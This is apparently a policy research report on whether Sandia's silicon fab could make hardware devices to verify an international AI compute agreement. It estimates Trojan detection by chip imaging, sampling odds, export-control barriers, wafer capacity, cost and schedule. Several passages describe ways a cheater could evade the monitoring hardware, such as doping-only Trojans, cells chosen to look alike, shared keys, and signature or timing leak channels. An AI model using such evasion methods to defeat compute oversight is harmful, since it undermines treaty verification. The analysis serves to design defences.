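The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software took another two to five hours per chip. It raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. Puschner and colleagues attribute many of them to dust and debris.

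A real Trojan would probably need several altered cells, so inspectors would have several chances to notice it. If they had a 50% chance of spotting each replaced cell, they would miss every cell of a ten-cell Trojan about once in 1,000 attempts. That assumes the misses are independent. The miss rate could be higher if a saboteur knew which cells looked alike under a microscope and chose those.

The test also relied on the original design being clean. It examined the cells but not the wiring above them, so the method would miss a change to the vias that customise a ViArray chip. A saboteur could also change only the doping, the atoms implanted in the silicon, which leaves the shapes of the cells intact and might not show up in an ordinary image.

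The team published its images, design files and software so others could build on the work. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, predicts in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could catch the changes the team missed.

### How much an old node helps

Sandia's larger features should make imaging faster. A 350-nanometre feature is about four times as wide as a 90-nanometre one, so each photograph can cover about 15 times the area in the same relative detail. If imaging time falls in proportion, a 40-square-millimetre co-processor from Sandia would take about 43 hours to image. A good optical microscope might also show much of the chip, though probably not the transistors' finest details, so laboratories without expensive equipment could do some of the checking. The glass layer in Sandia's wafers could help too, because choline hydroxide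 dissolves silicon much faster than glass and should stop at that layer.

The published test, however, gives little reason to go back to 350 nanometres. The blue team found every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. The 90-nanometre chip produced more false alarms than the other two, so image quality seems to have mattered more than the node. Inspectors might do just as well with a 90-nanometre chip from another fab.

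Kütt and Glaser built their own information barrier around much older hardware, an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only about 4,200 transistors, with 8-micron (8,000-nanometre) features. Two custom cards connect the computer to a standard radiation detector. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins, and adds up (*M* − *T*)²/*T* for all the bins, where *M* is the measured count in a bin and *T* is the count from a reference object. A high total means the objects differ. The prototype could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes.

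Kütt and Glaser argue mainly that a processor as weak as the 6502 leaves little room for hidden software functions. They also find it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat an instrument that nobody had yet designed. Imaging provides further reassurance, as enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its complete circuit. But the prototype's cards still contain newer components, including a commercial power module that Kütt and Glaser say would be straightforward to replace with simpler parts.

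New chips from Sandia would be simple enough to photograph, but they would lack the protection of age, because their engineers would know what they were for. The original 6502 has that protection but is probably too slow to hash an accelerator's logs. It runs at one megahertz in the Apple IIe and might need tens of thousands of clock cycles to hash 64 bytes, so it could hash perhaps one or two kilobytes a second, while one accelerator might produce ten kilobytes of logs a second. It could monitor a tamper sensor, but it uses too much power to run for years on a small battery.

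### Choosing chips at random

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. Suppose a fab delivers *N* chips, *k* of which contain a Trojan, and inspectors destroy *n* of them. The first chip they pick is clean with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If it is, the next is clean with probability (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that every sampled chip is clean, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is:

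*P* = 1 − [(*N* − *k*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *k* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)]

The table shows the results for a batch of 1,000 chips, assuming that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine.

| Chips destroyed | 1 altered chip | 10 altered chips | 100 altered chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
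| 300 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

In larger batches, the chance of detection from destroying a fixed number of chips depends almost entirely on the share that are altered. If a tenth are altered, destroying 30 chips gives about a 96% chance of detection, whether the batch contains 1,000 or 100,000.

The number of bad chips a cheater needs depends on the device. Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 accelerators, with one co-processor in each four-accelerator server. To hide a training run on 10,000 accelerators, the cheater would have to corrupt 2,500 of the 25,000 co-processors, and a sample of 30 would probably expose the scheme. If the agreement instead used bandwidth-limiting interlocks, each serving a pod of 128 accelerators, the cheater would need about 80 bad devices out of nearly 800. Testing 30 of them would give about the same odds of detection, but it would destroy nearly 4% of the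 interlocks, compared with about 0.1% of the co-processors.

If all the devices shared one secret key, a single bad chip could be enough to cheat, and sampling would probably miss it. Designers should therefore give each device its own key.

Chips on the same wafer normally come from the same masks, so a Trojan in a mask would appear across the whole wafer. Destructively inspecting one chip from every wafer would catch it, even if the fab had altered only one wafer. To avoid detection, the fab would have to swap masks partway through printing a wafer or alter chips individually with an ion beam, which is slow. Inspectors would have to verify which wafer each chip came from, either by watching the wafers being cut or by checking the labels some other way.

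Imperfect imaging would require larger samples. If a tenth of the chips were bad and inspectors recognised only half of those, they would need to examine about 60 chips instead of 30 for the same chance of detection. Larger samples would not help if their method could not detect the type of Trojan used. Imaging 30 co-processors at 43 hours each would take one microscope almost two months, so the parties would probably want several.

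The parties should choose the sample after delivery, so that the fab cannot set aside clean chips for inspection. Each side could submit a sealed number, and the sum could determine which chips they inspect. They should load the secret keys only into the remaining chips.

### Publishing the design

Inspecting a sample can show that the chips match the design, but the design itself might contain a Trojan. The parties could write the design together and publish it. Britain and Norway took this approach in a project launched in 2007, the first in which a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one developed an information barrier together. Their software and circuit diagrams are freely available online.

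Publication would help most at the design stage, which Coleman's panel rated as high-risk. Reviewers could still miss a deliberate flaw that looked like an honest mistake. The parties would also have to trust the software that turns code into a layout. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) notes that many of the companies that make such software are American. Each side could run the software on its own computers and compare the layouts, which would expose interference with one side's copy but not a flaw in both.

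### Two devices made by rivals

Each government could also make its own version of a device. The parties could install both beside every accelerator and accept a report only if the two devices agreed, so a cheater would have to corrupt both. Sandia could make the American version without any Chinese staff entering its fab, and a Chinese fab could make the other. This would at least double the amount of verification hardware.

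Using two devices makes secrecy harder because either one could leak. Engineers could reduce this risk by specifying the exact contents of every report, so that the two reports would have to match bit for bit before signing. A device might still hide information in its signature, but some signature methods allow only one valid signature per message. A device could also send signals through the timing of its messages, so the host would want to release them on a fixed schedule.

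Pairing works less well for devices that block activity. If either device could stop an accelerator, each government could sabotage the other's data centres. If stopping it required both devices, the host could use its own to prevent the shutdown. Pairing is therefore most useful for co-processors that record and sign.

### Making the chips in a third country

A fab in a third country would take production out of both governments' hands. Both could post observers there and compare samples from the same batch. The United States has accredited a trusted supplier abroad, Silanna Semiconductor in Sydney (Dondero 2011, *Rad-Hard Enabling Technologies and Trusted ASICs*, a Sandia presentation). But Australia is an American ally, so China would be unlikely to consider it neutral.

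If the fab were in a country that both sides accepted, their intelligence services might still try to recruit its staff. Observers would help only if they knew the process well enough to notice a wrong step among hundreds, and they would still need to destroy and photograph a sample of the chips. The main benefit of such a location would therefore be access to the plant, since neither side would have to open a military site to the other.

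### Export controls and a closed site

American export controls could prevent Sandia National Laboratories from giving inspectors what they need. Sandia labels both its CMOS production and its custom ASIC design kits as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence items, services and related data. The National Academies explain that a company must get a licence or written agreement from the State Department before exporting any of these. The rules also restrict sharing controlled information with foreign nationals who are not permanent US residents, so showing a controlled document to a Chinese inspector in New Mexico could count as an export. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for China.

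The blue team in Puschner and colleagues' test needed the layout file to know what each part of the chip should look like. A layout for Sandia's process would contain cells from its controlled design kit, so Sandia could not publish it without government approval. Publishing only the code would leave inspectors with nothing to compare their images against. If Sandia handed over finished chips, a Chinese laboratory could also take them apart and study its radiation-hardening techniques.

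An Air Force programme offers a partial precedent. It wanted a commercial foundry to make custom chips for military GPS receivers, but the foundry could not do so under ITAR at the time. Engineers designed the chips to have no military features when manufactured, and the State Department ruled that ITAR did not cover them in that form. Coleman reports that gaining access to the technology took more than two years. A verification device might qualify for a similar ruling, but that would not necessarily release the design kit for Sandia's process. Sandia might have to design new cells without radiation hardening and seek approval to publish them. A government that had already decided to sign an AI agreement could speed this up by granting an exemption.

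The site would also stay closed, since a visitor could learn weapon secrets there, perhaps including how many warhead parts the plant was making. China would probably be just as unwilling to let Americans into its own military fab. Sampling avoids this problem because inspectors need the finished chips and the layout, which they can get without a visit. If Washington approved the release of an unhardened layout, Sandia could supply the American half of each pair of devices without letting Chinese inspectors into the plant.

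## How many devices the fab could make

AI companies buy millions of accelerators, far more than the thousands of chips that Sandia's silicon fab makes. With a tenth of its wafers, the fab could probably make enough slow interlocks for most of the accelerators sold in a year. If it used those wafers for co-processors instead, it would make enough for only about one large data centre.

### How many wafers the fab starts

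A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production. In 2016, Sanchez and Molley gave 1,000 a year for custom ASICs and multi-project wafers at Sandia's fab, which still used 6-inch wafers. By comparison, SkyWater (2025) bought an 8-inch fab in Austin, Texas, with a capacity of about 400,000 a year, roughly 400 times as many.

Sandia's fab may once have been busier. Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL/NM FY2000 SWEIS Annual Review*, an environmental report, lists 4,000 wafers for fiscal 2000 and allows for up to 7,500 a year. However, the figure for 1996–97 is also 4,000, and several other facilities in the review have the same activity levels for both periods. The 4,000 may be a planning level that nobody updated, and it probably includes research wafers.

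The machines could probably handle more than 1,000 wafers a year. At 600 steps each, 1,000 wafers need 600,000 steps. The fab runs about 6,200 hours a year on its five-day schedule, so the line has to complete roughly 100 steps an hour. Sandia National Laboratories counts more than 150 sets of equipment at MESA. Some belong to the compound-semiconductor fab, but at that volume the average machine seems to handle only about one wafer an hour. Staff and frequent changes between products are therefore more likely than machine speed to limit output. Running at weekends would add 40% to the hours.

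Extra money has increased production before. According to *MESA complex starts largest production series* (2015), a Sandia press release, the W88 and B61 weapon programmes paid for staff and materials beyond the fab's basic funding. A verification programme could also pay for more staff and materials, but it would need people with security clearances and experience of the process.

The laboratory as a whole is due to grow, since NNSA chose the largest of three plans to 2040 in the Department of Energy's *Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement for Continued Operation of Sandia National Laboratories/New Mexico* (2026). But about a third of the construction specific to that plan would go in an area used mainly for support services, explosive components and battery testing. The fab will not necessarily start more wafers as the laboratory grows, so 1,000 a year remains the most reasonable starting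 point.

### What the weapons programme leaves over

Weapons work has priority for those wafers. In 2020, GAO reported that Sandia would start making chips for the W87-1 warhead in fiscal 2026, four years before the first warhead was due to be finished. Two more warheads were due to enter production after 2025, and the Air Force had ordered chips for a new missile fuze. Verification chips for a treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to fit into a busy production schedule.

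Sandia's delivery figures are a poor guide to its spare capacity. GAO reports that MESA delivered about 300,000 parts across 43 products in 2019, but few of them can have been newly made silicon ASICs. Mike Holmes, who ran the conversion to 8-inch wafers, told SEMI, a chip-industry association, that committed production would stop in August 2018 and resume in July 2021. In between, the silicon fab made only prototypes and research parts. Most of the 2019 parts probably came from the compound-semiconductor fab or from silicon wafers finished earlier. McCormick lists 16 radio-frequency chips and eight compound-semiconductor circuits among MESA's products.

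Sanchez and Molley give a more useful count, reporting that Sandia had delivered more than 30,000 radiation-hardened ASICs by September 2016, along with more than 150,000 compound-semiconductor parts. If a typical ASIC measured 100 square millimetres and half of them worked, 30,000 would need about 420 of the old 6-inch wafers, less than half a year's starts. If Sandia used three years' worth of wafers, each wafer produced only ten delivered chips instead of about 72. Weapon chips go through demanding tests, some of which destroy samples, and some wafers never become products. Fewer chips would probably be lost in making treaty devices, but estimates based on wafer area are still closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

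A tenth of the wafers, or 100 a year, seems a reasonable allowance for a verification programme that does not displace weapon parts. Sandia has not offered this share, and in a busy year it could have no wafers to spare.

### From wafers to chips

A common formula estimates how many whole chips fit on a round wafer:

*N* = π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one chip. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge, which matter more when the chips are large. For a 200-millimetre wafer and a chip of 100 square millimetres, the formula gives 314 − 44 = 270 chips.

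The table assumes that half the chips work. The areas are rough estimates for CMOS7. Those for the tamper sensor and slow interlock include room for circuits and connections beyond their basic logic, and the co-processor's includes room for some memory. The last row uses the size of Eiger and Whistler, Sandia's structured ASICs.

| Chip area | Possible device | Chips per wafer | Working chips from 1,000 wafers | Working chips from 100 wafers |
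|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm² | Custom tamper sensor | 7,630 | 3.8 million | 382,000 |
| 25 mm² | Custom slow interlock | 1,170 | 584,000 | 58,400 |
| 100 mm² | Reduced co-processor | 270 | 135,000 | 13,500 |
| 144 mm² | Sensor or slow interlock on a structured ASIC | 181 | 91,000 | 9,100 |

Making the 1,000 wafers in the table's largest column would take the fab's entire assumed capacity, leaving none for warheads. That column also assumes that Sandia starts as many 8-inch wafers as it once started 6-inch ones. A 6-inch wafer would hold only 143 chips of 100 square millimetres, compared with 270 on an 8-inch wafer.

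The formula leaves out the gaps that the saw needs between chips. A gap of 0.1 millimetres would cut the number of 4-square-millimetre chips by about 9% but have little effect on the number of large ones.

Assuming a 50% yield for every size is also a simplification, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, averaging *D* per unit of area, the share of chips of area *S* without a defect is e^(−*SD*). If *D* is 0.7 per square centimetre, which gives a yield of about 50% at 100 square millimetres, the yield would be about 97% for the small sensor and 37% for a structured ASIC. A chip of 400 square millimetres, the size that Sandia tried and dropped, would yield about 6%, or three or four working chips per wafer.

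### How many accelerators need watching

Nobody has an exact count of the world's AI accelerators. Chip companies generally report revenue instead of units, so analysts divide sales by an estimated price. At $30,000 each, for example, $30 billion of sales would mean a million accelerators. The count also depends on the definition of an accelerator, because one of Nvidia's Blackwell packages contains two large chips and could count as one or two.

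For a rough comparison, we can assume 20 million accelerators are in service and companies ship another 10 million a year. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An early agreement might instead cover 100,000 accelerators at a few declared sites.

The number of devices needed depends on where they go. Many servers hold eight accelerators rather than the four in an NVL72 tray, and each bandwidth-limiting interlock would serve a pod of 128. Inspectors could also carry devices from server to server and check a random sample. The last row of the table shows how many checks would give them a 95% chance of finding a secret training run on 10,000 accelerators.

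| Devices needed | 100,000 accelerators | 10 million shipped in a year | 20 million in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 100,000 | 10 million | 20 million |
| One per eight-accelerator server | 12,500 | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| One per pod of 128 | 780 | 78,000 | 156,000 |
| Random checks | About 30 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

An H100 accelerator draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the power for the server, network and cooling might double that. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would hold about 700,000 accelerators in nearly 90,000 servers. With one co-processor per server, Sandia's entire annual output would equip about one and a half such data centres.

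### A fleet, a pilot or a few prototypes

Each estimate is based on one device getting all 100 wafers a year. If the programme made several devices, they would have to share those wafers.

| Device | Accelerators per device | Accelerators covered each year | What Sandia could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom slow interlock | 128 | 7.5 million | Most new accelerators |
| Slow interlock on a structured ASIC | 128 | 1.2 million | A large pilot |
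| Custom tamper sensor | 8 | 3.1 million | A large pilot, or more with outside packaging |
| Co-processor that records and signs | 8 | 108,000 | A pilot |
| Trusted half of a fast interlock | 1 | 13,500 | Prototypes and a small trial |

**The slow interlock** is the only device Sandia could plausibly supply for a whole fleet. Equipping every new pod would take about 134 wafers a year, and equipping the pods already in service would take another 268 in total. Fitting one interlock per 72-accelerator rack instead would take about 240 wafers a year for new racks. Even structured ASICs, which would leave most of their area unused in this job, could cover more than a million accelerators.

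**Tamper sensor** output is limited by packaging and testing. A hundred wafers would yield 382,000 sensors, more than the number of parts the whole MESA complex delivered in 2019. Sandia could send finished wafers to an accredited contractor, but the parties would then have to monitor another site. Supplying one sensor for every new server would take about a third of the fab's wafers and four times as many deliveries as MESA made in 2019. If each accelerator needed its own enclosure, demand would be eight times higher, which is more than the whole fab could make.

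Sandia could make enough **co-processors** for a pilot. A hundred wafers would supply an agreement covering 100,000 accelerators, with about a thousand devices left for spares and inspection. But equipping every new server in the world would take more than 9,000 wafers a year. If 5% of the devices in a fully equipped fleet failed each year, replacing them would take 125,000 chips, nearly the fab's entire annual output.

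Sandia's 180-nanometre process might shrink the same co-processor to about 26 square millimetres, so 100 wafers would provide enough for more than 400,000 accelerators. Supplying every new server would still take over 2,000 wafers a year, twice the assumed capacity. Designers might also prefer to use the saved space for OpenTitan's defences against attackers, which would cancel much of the reduction in size.

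**Fast interlocks and co-processors that recompute results** would remain prototypes. A fast interlock needs one trusted chip per network card, or about one per accelerator, so 100 wafers would supply a cluster of 13,500 accelerators. A 350-nanometre co-processor could recompute too little to justify making many, but a small batch could show whether the method works. Sandia National Laboratories describes its fabs as especially good at taking technology from readiness level three (an early laboratory demonstration) to level six (a working prototype in a realistic setting).

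Random checks would let Sandia's small output cover a much larger fleet. If inspectors moved 300 portable co-processors every day, they could make 6,000 checks in 20 days, enough for a 95% chance of finding a secret run of 10,000 accelerators in a fleet of 20 million. A couple of wafers would supply the devices. This assumes that the run continues for all 20 days and that checking any accelerator in it would reveal it. Operators must also not learn in advance which servers the inspectors will choose, or they could move the secret work elsewhere. The two governments would have to let inspectors plug devices into their data centres at short notice, which may be harder to negotiate than a permanent device in every server.

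Inspecting the chips could also slow production. If the parties photographed one chip from every wafer to look for hardware Trojans, each 100-square-millimetre co-processor might take about 108 hours at the speed estimated for Sandia's larger features. One microscope working around the clock would need nearly 15 months to check the chips from 100 wafers, and checking one chip from every wafer the fab makes in a year would take about 12 microscopes. Inspection would use up less than 1% of the working co-processors.

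### The assumption that matters most

The number of accelerators per device has the greatest effect on these results. Under the assumptions above, 100 wafers of co-processors would cover 108,000 accelerators. They would cover 13,500 if each accelerator needed its own co-processor, and about 970,000 if one co-processor could serve a 72-accelerator rack. Raising the yield from 25% to 90% would increase the total only from 54,000 to 194,000.

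Designers therefore influence the size of a programme more than the fab does. A co-processor with several connections could collect logs from a whole rack over the slow management bus, which would save more wafers than any likely improvement in yield. But one stolen key or faulty chip would then affect 72 accelerators instead of eight.

Shrinking the co-processor from 100 to 25 square millimetres would also more than quadruple the number made from each wafer. If the fab could start 4,000 wafers a year, a tenth of them would supply co-processors for about 430,000 accelerators, still only 2% of a fleet of 20 million. NNSA could refuse to release any wafers while it builds new warheads, so even a pilot would need a firm allocation in advance.

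## What it would cost and how long it would take

Sandia could probably make pilot batches of slow interlocks for about $5 million and of co-processors for about $30 million. Most of the money would pay for designing and checking the chips rather than making them. The interlocks might be ready in one to two years. The co-processors would take two and a half to four years, or longer if work on warhead chips delayed them. Nobody has published a price for any of these devices, so the figures are rough estimates built up part by part.

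### Why $940 a part is not a price

The simplest estimate, MESA's budget divided by its output, is roughly $940 a part. GAO put the budget at an estimated $283 million for fiscal 2020, and the complex had delivered about 300,000 parts the year before.

The average counts every part equally, although Sandia National Laboratories' product range includes a single high-voltage diode as well as 13 custom ASICs. The budget also covers much more than production. About $28 million went to research that the laboratory chose itself, and another $36 million came through a programme that includes research for the Air Force and other sponsors. NNSA's infrastructure office provided $78 million, mainly to run and maintain the buildings.

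The average cost per part could be far below the cost of an ASIC. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 290,000 of the parts were simple ones, such as transistors, that cost $100 each, and the other 10,000 were ASICs. Without the $64 million for research, the budget would be $219 million. The simple parts would account for $29 million of that, leaving $190 million for the ASICs, or $19,000 each. Different assumptions would give a very different answer, so a cost estimate has to be based on the work involved.

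### What commercial foundries charge

Foundries usually quote prices in confidence, so the table gives rough estimates of what a commercial customer might pay, as a baseline for Sandia's costs.

| | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of masks | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–250,000 | $500,000–1 million |
| One 8-inch wafer | $500–1,000 | $800–1,500 | $2,000–3,000 |
| Space on a shared run, per square millimetre | $500–1,000 | $1,000–1,500 | $2,500–4,000 |

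A mask set costs more at newer nodes because the patterns are finer and the process usually needs more masks. At 350 nanometres, a set costs less than a year of one engineer's time, so a programme could afford to correct a mistake and order a second set. This is useful for a device that nobody has built before.

Sharing a run saves money only on small chips. A tamper sensor of 4 square millimetres would cost $2,000 to $4,000 at these prices, though many foundries set a minimum area. A co-processor of 100 square millimetres would cost $50,000 to $100,000, about as much as a set of masks made for it alone.

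### A cost estimate for three devices

Sandia's wafers would cost far more than a commercial foundry's because it spreads its fixed costs over so few. If half of MESA's 2020 budget supported the silicon fab, and the fab started 1,000 wafers a year, each wafer would cost about $140,000. That is probably too high for an outside customer, because it includes research and upkeep that NNSA would pay for anyway. The estimates below use $50,000 per wafer, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

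They also assume that an engineer costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, which is plausible for a weapons laboratory. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, lists $20.4 billion for NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2026 and about 60,000 people at its sites, or about $340,000 a person.

The interlock uses a structured ASIC and needs five engineers for a year. The sensor needs ten engineers for 18 months, and the co-processor needs 20 for two years. Inspectors photograph one chip from every wafer, using a microscope that costs $200 an hour. All the figures in the table are estimates. The first two rows are numbers of wafers and chips, the last two are in dollars, and the rest are in millions of dollars.

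| | Slow interlock | Tamper sensor | Co-processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Working chips | 910 | 382,000 | 13,500 |
| Design | 2.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Masks, including one correction | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making the wafers | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Packaging and testing | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Qualification and inspection | 2.3 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Total | 5.5 | 19.1 | 31.3 |
| Cost per chip | $6,000 | $50 | $2,300 |
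| Cost per accelerator covered | $47 | $6 | $290 |

Qualification means proving that the chips survive heat, ageing and power faults. For these devices, it would also include paying skilled attackers to try to break them. If each government insisted on its own full set of tests, qualification would cost roughly twice as much.

Design accounts for half the cost of the co-processor, and wafers for only 16%. A commercial foundry charging $1,000 a wafer would reduce the total from $31.3 million to $26.4 million. If Sandia charged $140,000 a wafer, the total would rise to about $40 million. For a pilot, the parties should choose a fab mainly for trust and speed, since the price of wafers makes little difference.

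The price per wafer matters more at high volume. Putting a co-processor in every new eight-accelerator server would take about 9,300 wafers a year, which would cost about $460 million at $50,000 per wafer or $9 million at $1,000. Sandia could not make that many anyway, but the difference in cost is a strong reason to plan for a commercial fab if a pilot leads to a large order.

The tamper sensor's price also depends on volume. The $50 figure assumes the programme needs all 382,000 chips. An agreement covering 100,000 accelerators would need only 12,500 sensors, one per server, and these would fit on four wafers. The total cost would fall to about $10.5 million, but each sensor would cost $840.

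Even the co-processor would add only about 1% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. But the estimates leave out circuit boards, enclosures, batteries, installation and inspectors' salaries, which together could easily exceed the cost of the chips. The design costs are also uncertain. Sandia's SEEEC project, which planned to join a trusted processor to commercial chips, had $9 million over three years, so $16 million for a finished co-processor is the right order of magnitude, but a design team that had to satisfy reviewers from two rival governments might need much more.

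### Keeping the plant open

NNSA already pays to maintain the plant a treaty customer would rely on. Between 2012 and 2019, it spent $150 million to keep the silicon fab working until 2025. About $123 million went to equipment, including machines for 8-inch wafers. The other $27 million paid for about 25 building projects, such as water tanks and part of the acid exhaust system. Officials told GAO that the work finished early and under budget. NNSA's reviewers rejected Sandia's proposed $2.5 billion replacement because it would cost too much and take too long.

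NNSA plans to spend roughly $1 billion by 2040. About $900 million of that, or $45 million a year, is for buildings and equipment across MESA. Another $170 million is for the 180-nanometre process and the FPGAs that Sandia wants to make with it, including about $70 million for some 30 new machines.

NNSA has since added a project to expand photolithography, the step that prints each layer's pattern on the wafer. The project would give MESA new clean-room space by fiscal 2032 for about $400 million, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026). The estimate from the first design was $332 million to $350 million, but outside reviewers had not finished checking it, so the department gave Congress a rougher, higher figure.

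NNSA asked for money to start in fiscal 2026, but Congress provided none. The Department of Energy has requested $51 million for fiscal 2027 and expects to ask for about $290 million more over the following four years. If the $400 million estimate holds, nearly $60 million more would be needed after that. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* reports that, according to the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, Congress still needs to settle its overall spending totals for fiscal 2027, so the project could slip again.

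A full replacement for the silicon fab, called the Microelectronic Components Capability, is further off. In an internal plan from July 2024, NNSA rated it as highly important and put the need for it between 2030 and 2039. NNSA has not published a cost. In 2019, it hoped to finish a new building by 2030 and make weapon chips there by 2035, but the 2030 date now looks out of reach.

Even the published figures may be too optimistic. NNSA budget officials told GAO that early estimates for such projects often are. In 2023, NNSA expected an underground test facility in Nevada to cost at most $125.5 million. The estimate is now $233.2 million, and the completion date has moved from 2026 to 2030.

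The new clean room would not help a verification programme before 2032, and building it beside a working production line could interrupt that line. The replacement fab is more promising because NNSA is still planning it. Including a separate area that foreign inspectors could visit in the design would be much cheaper than adding one to a finished weapons plant. But the fab's first chips would probably not arrive before the mid-2030s.

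### The terms for outside customers

Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026), a group that monitors the weapons laboratories, estimates that customers outside the Department of Energy will provide $1.6 billion, or 28.7%, of Sandia's total budget in fiscal 2027. These customers include the Defense Department, the FBI and the CIA. A government agency responsible for an AI agreement could become another customer, under three conditions that GAO describes.

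The customer must pay the full cost. Besides staff and materials, that probably includes a share of the general overheads that Sandia charges to all its programmes and uses partly to support MESA. The $50,000 wafer price above allows for this, but Sandia would have to calculate the actual charge.

Outside work must not hinder the department's mission, so wafers for a treaty would have to wait whenever they conflicted with production of warhead parts. Paying more would not move them up the queue. An agreement that promised devices by a fixed date would therefore need a backup supplier.

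The work must also not compete with private industry, and a commercial foundry could make the slow interlock and the tamper sensor, which are ordinary chips. Sandia could argue that the customer is buying a secure production line rather than a chip, but that argument may fail because private companies also hold Defense Department accreditation for trusted work.

The case for using Sandia is stronger for work that few companies could do, such as joining trusted chips to commercial ones, attacking prototypes to find their weaknesses, or photographing finished chips to look for hardware Trojans. These jobs would also use few of the fab's scarce wafers. A foundry might then make the chips while Sandia helped design and inspect them.

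The rules cover only outside customers, so they would probably not apply if Congress gave responsibility for AI verification to NNSA's own programme to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The chips would then be part of the department's own mission. The programme could also argue within NNSA for wafers. It accounts for $336 million of Sandia's fiscal 2027 budget, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, and would still be competing with $3.5 billion of nuclear weapons work at the laboratory.

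### From design to delivery

The table estimates how many months each device would take if Sandia had engineers and wafers available. The estimates for the two custom chips include 13 to 26 weeks to process the wafers, based on GAO's figure of 26 weeks and Sandia's later claim to have halved its production cycles. The interlock would take less time because Sandia would only have to add the custom layers to partly finished wafers.

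| | Slow interlock | Tamper sensor | Co-processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6–9 | 9–12 | 12–18 |
| Masks and first wafers | 2–3 | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| Packaging and testing the first chips | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Corrections and production run | 2–3 | 5–8 | 6–9 |
| Qualification and inspection | 3–6 | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| Total months | 14–23 | 25–41 | 30–49 |

Weapon chips take far longer. Sandia told GAO that it has historically started designing and producing ASICs about ten years before the first finished warhead. Treaty chips could skip the radiation tests and would not have to wait for the rest of a warhead, but they would face other delays. The parties would have to agree on what the chips do before engineers could finish the design, and the U.S. government would have to decide whether inspectors could see the layout. A similar decision on military GPS chips took more than two years.

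The fab seems reliable. By January 2025 it had delivered 186 consecutive batches of wafers on or ahead of schedule, according to Sandia News. The laboratory's management is unlikely to change partway through, because NNSA has extended the operating contract to as late as April 2037, Defense Daily reports. The bigger risk is that Sandia might not schedule the treaty wafers soon enough.

### The queue for warhead chips

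The Department of Energy is running seven warhead modernisation programmes. Its budget gives dates for finished weapons but not for their chips, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on GAO's rule of thumb that chip production begins three to five years before the first warhead is finished.

| Warhead | Carried by | First warhead due | Likely start of chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
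| W80-4 | Air-launched cruise missile | September 2027 | Already under way in 2020 |
| W80-5 | Sea-launched cruise missile | In time for limited deployment by September 2032 | 2027–2029 |
| W87-1 | Land-based missile | Fiscal 2033 | 2028–2030 |
| W93 | Submarine-launched missile | Fiscal 2035 | 2030–2032 |

The first W87-1 is now due three years later than GAO reported in 2020. Sandia may have kept the original chip production date of fiscal 2026 and stockpiled the chips, or moved production to around 2029. The W80-5 might need fewer new chips because it is based largely on existing designs.

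If a verification programme began in January 2027, its slow interlocks would need only ten production wafers between late 2027 and early 2028, probably before the W87-1 reaches the fab in volume. The co-processor would be ready for production between mid-2028 and spring 2029, when chips for the W87-1 and perhaps the W80-5 could be on the line. Its 100 wafers would be much harder to fit in. A delay of six months to a year would push delivery to as late as 2032.

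Scher and Thiergart of MIRI estimate that governments could add a secure processor and a protective enclosure to existing servers in one to three years. That estimate covers the whole retrofit, so the chips would have to be ready well before the end. Sandia's slow interlock could meet that schedule, and the tamper sensor might. A custom co-processor probably could not, even if warhead work didn't delay it, so the first co-processors would have to use existing chips.

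Designing the co-processor at Sandia before a treaty is signed would cost about $16 million and cut the wait after signature to between 18 and 31 months. If Sandia also made, tested and corrected the first chips in advance, only the production run and final checks would remain, which might take a year. The government would lose the money if no agreement followed or if the other side rejected the design. Rejection would be less likely if Chinese engineers helped write the specification before Sandia began.

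## Other fabs and chips that could do the same job

Several other American fabs make smaller and faster chips than Sandia's, and some make more than a hundred times as many. SkyWater's plant in Minnesota could make enough co-processors for a year's new AI servers in less than a week. Chips already on sale would be even quicker for a first trial. Sandia's fab remains attractive for small batches of simple devices that the US government wants to control from design to packaging.

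### MIT Lincoln Laboratory

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre with its own fab, for the Defense Department. The laboratory's brochure *Microsystems Prototyping Foundry* (2023) describes the fab as the US government's most capable. It can make 90-nanometre circuits on 8-inch wafers. DMEA has given it the same Category 1A status as Sandia, which covers chip design, manufacture and packaging.

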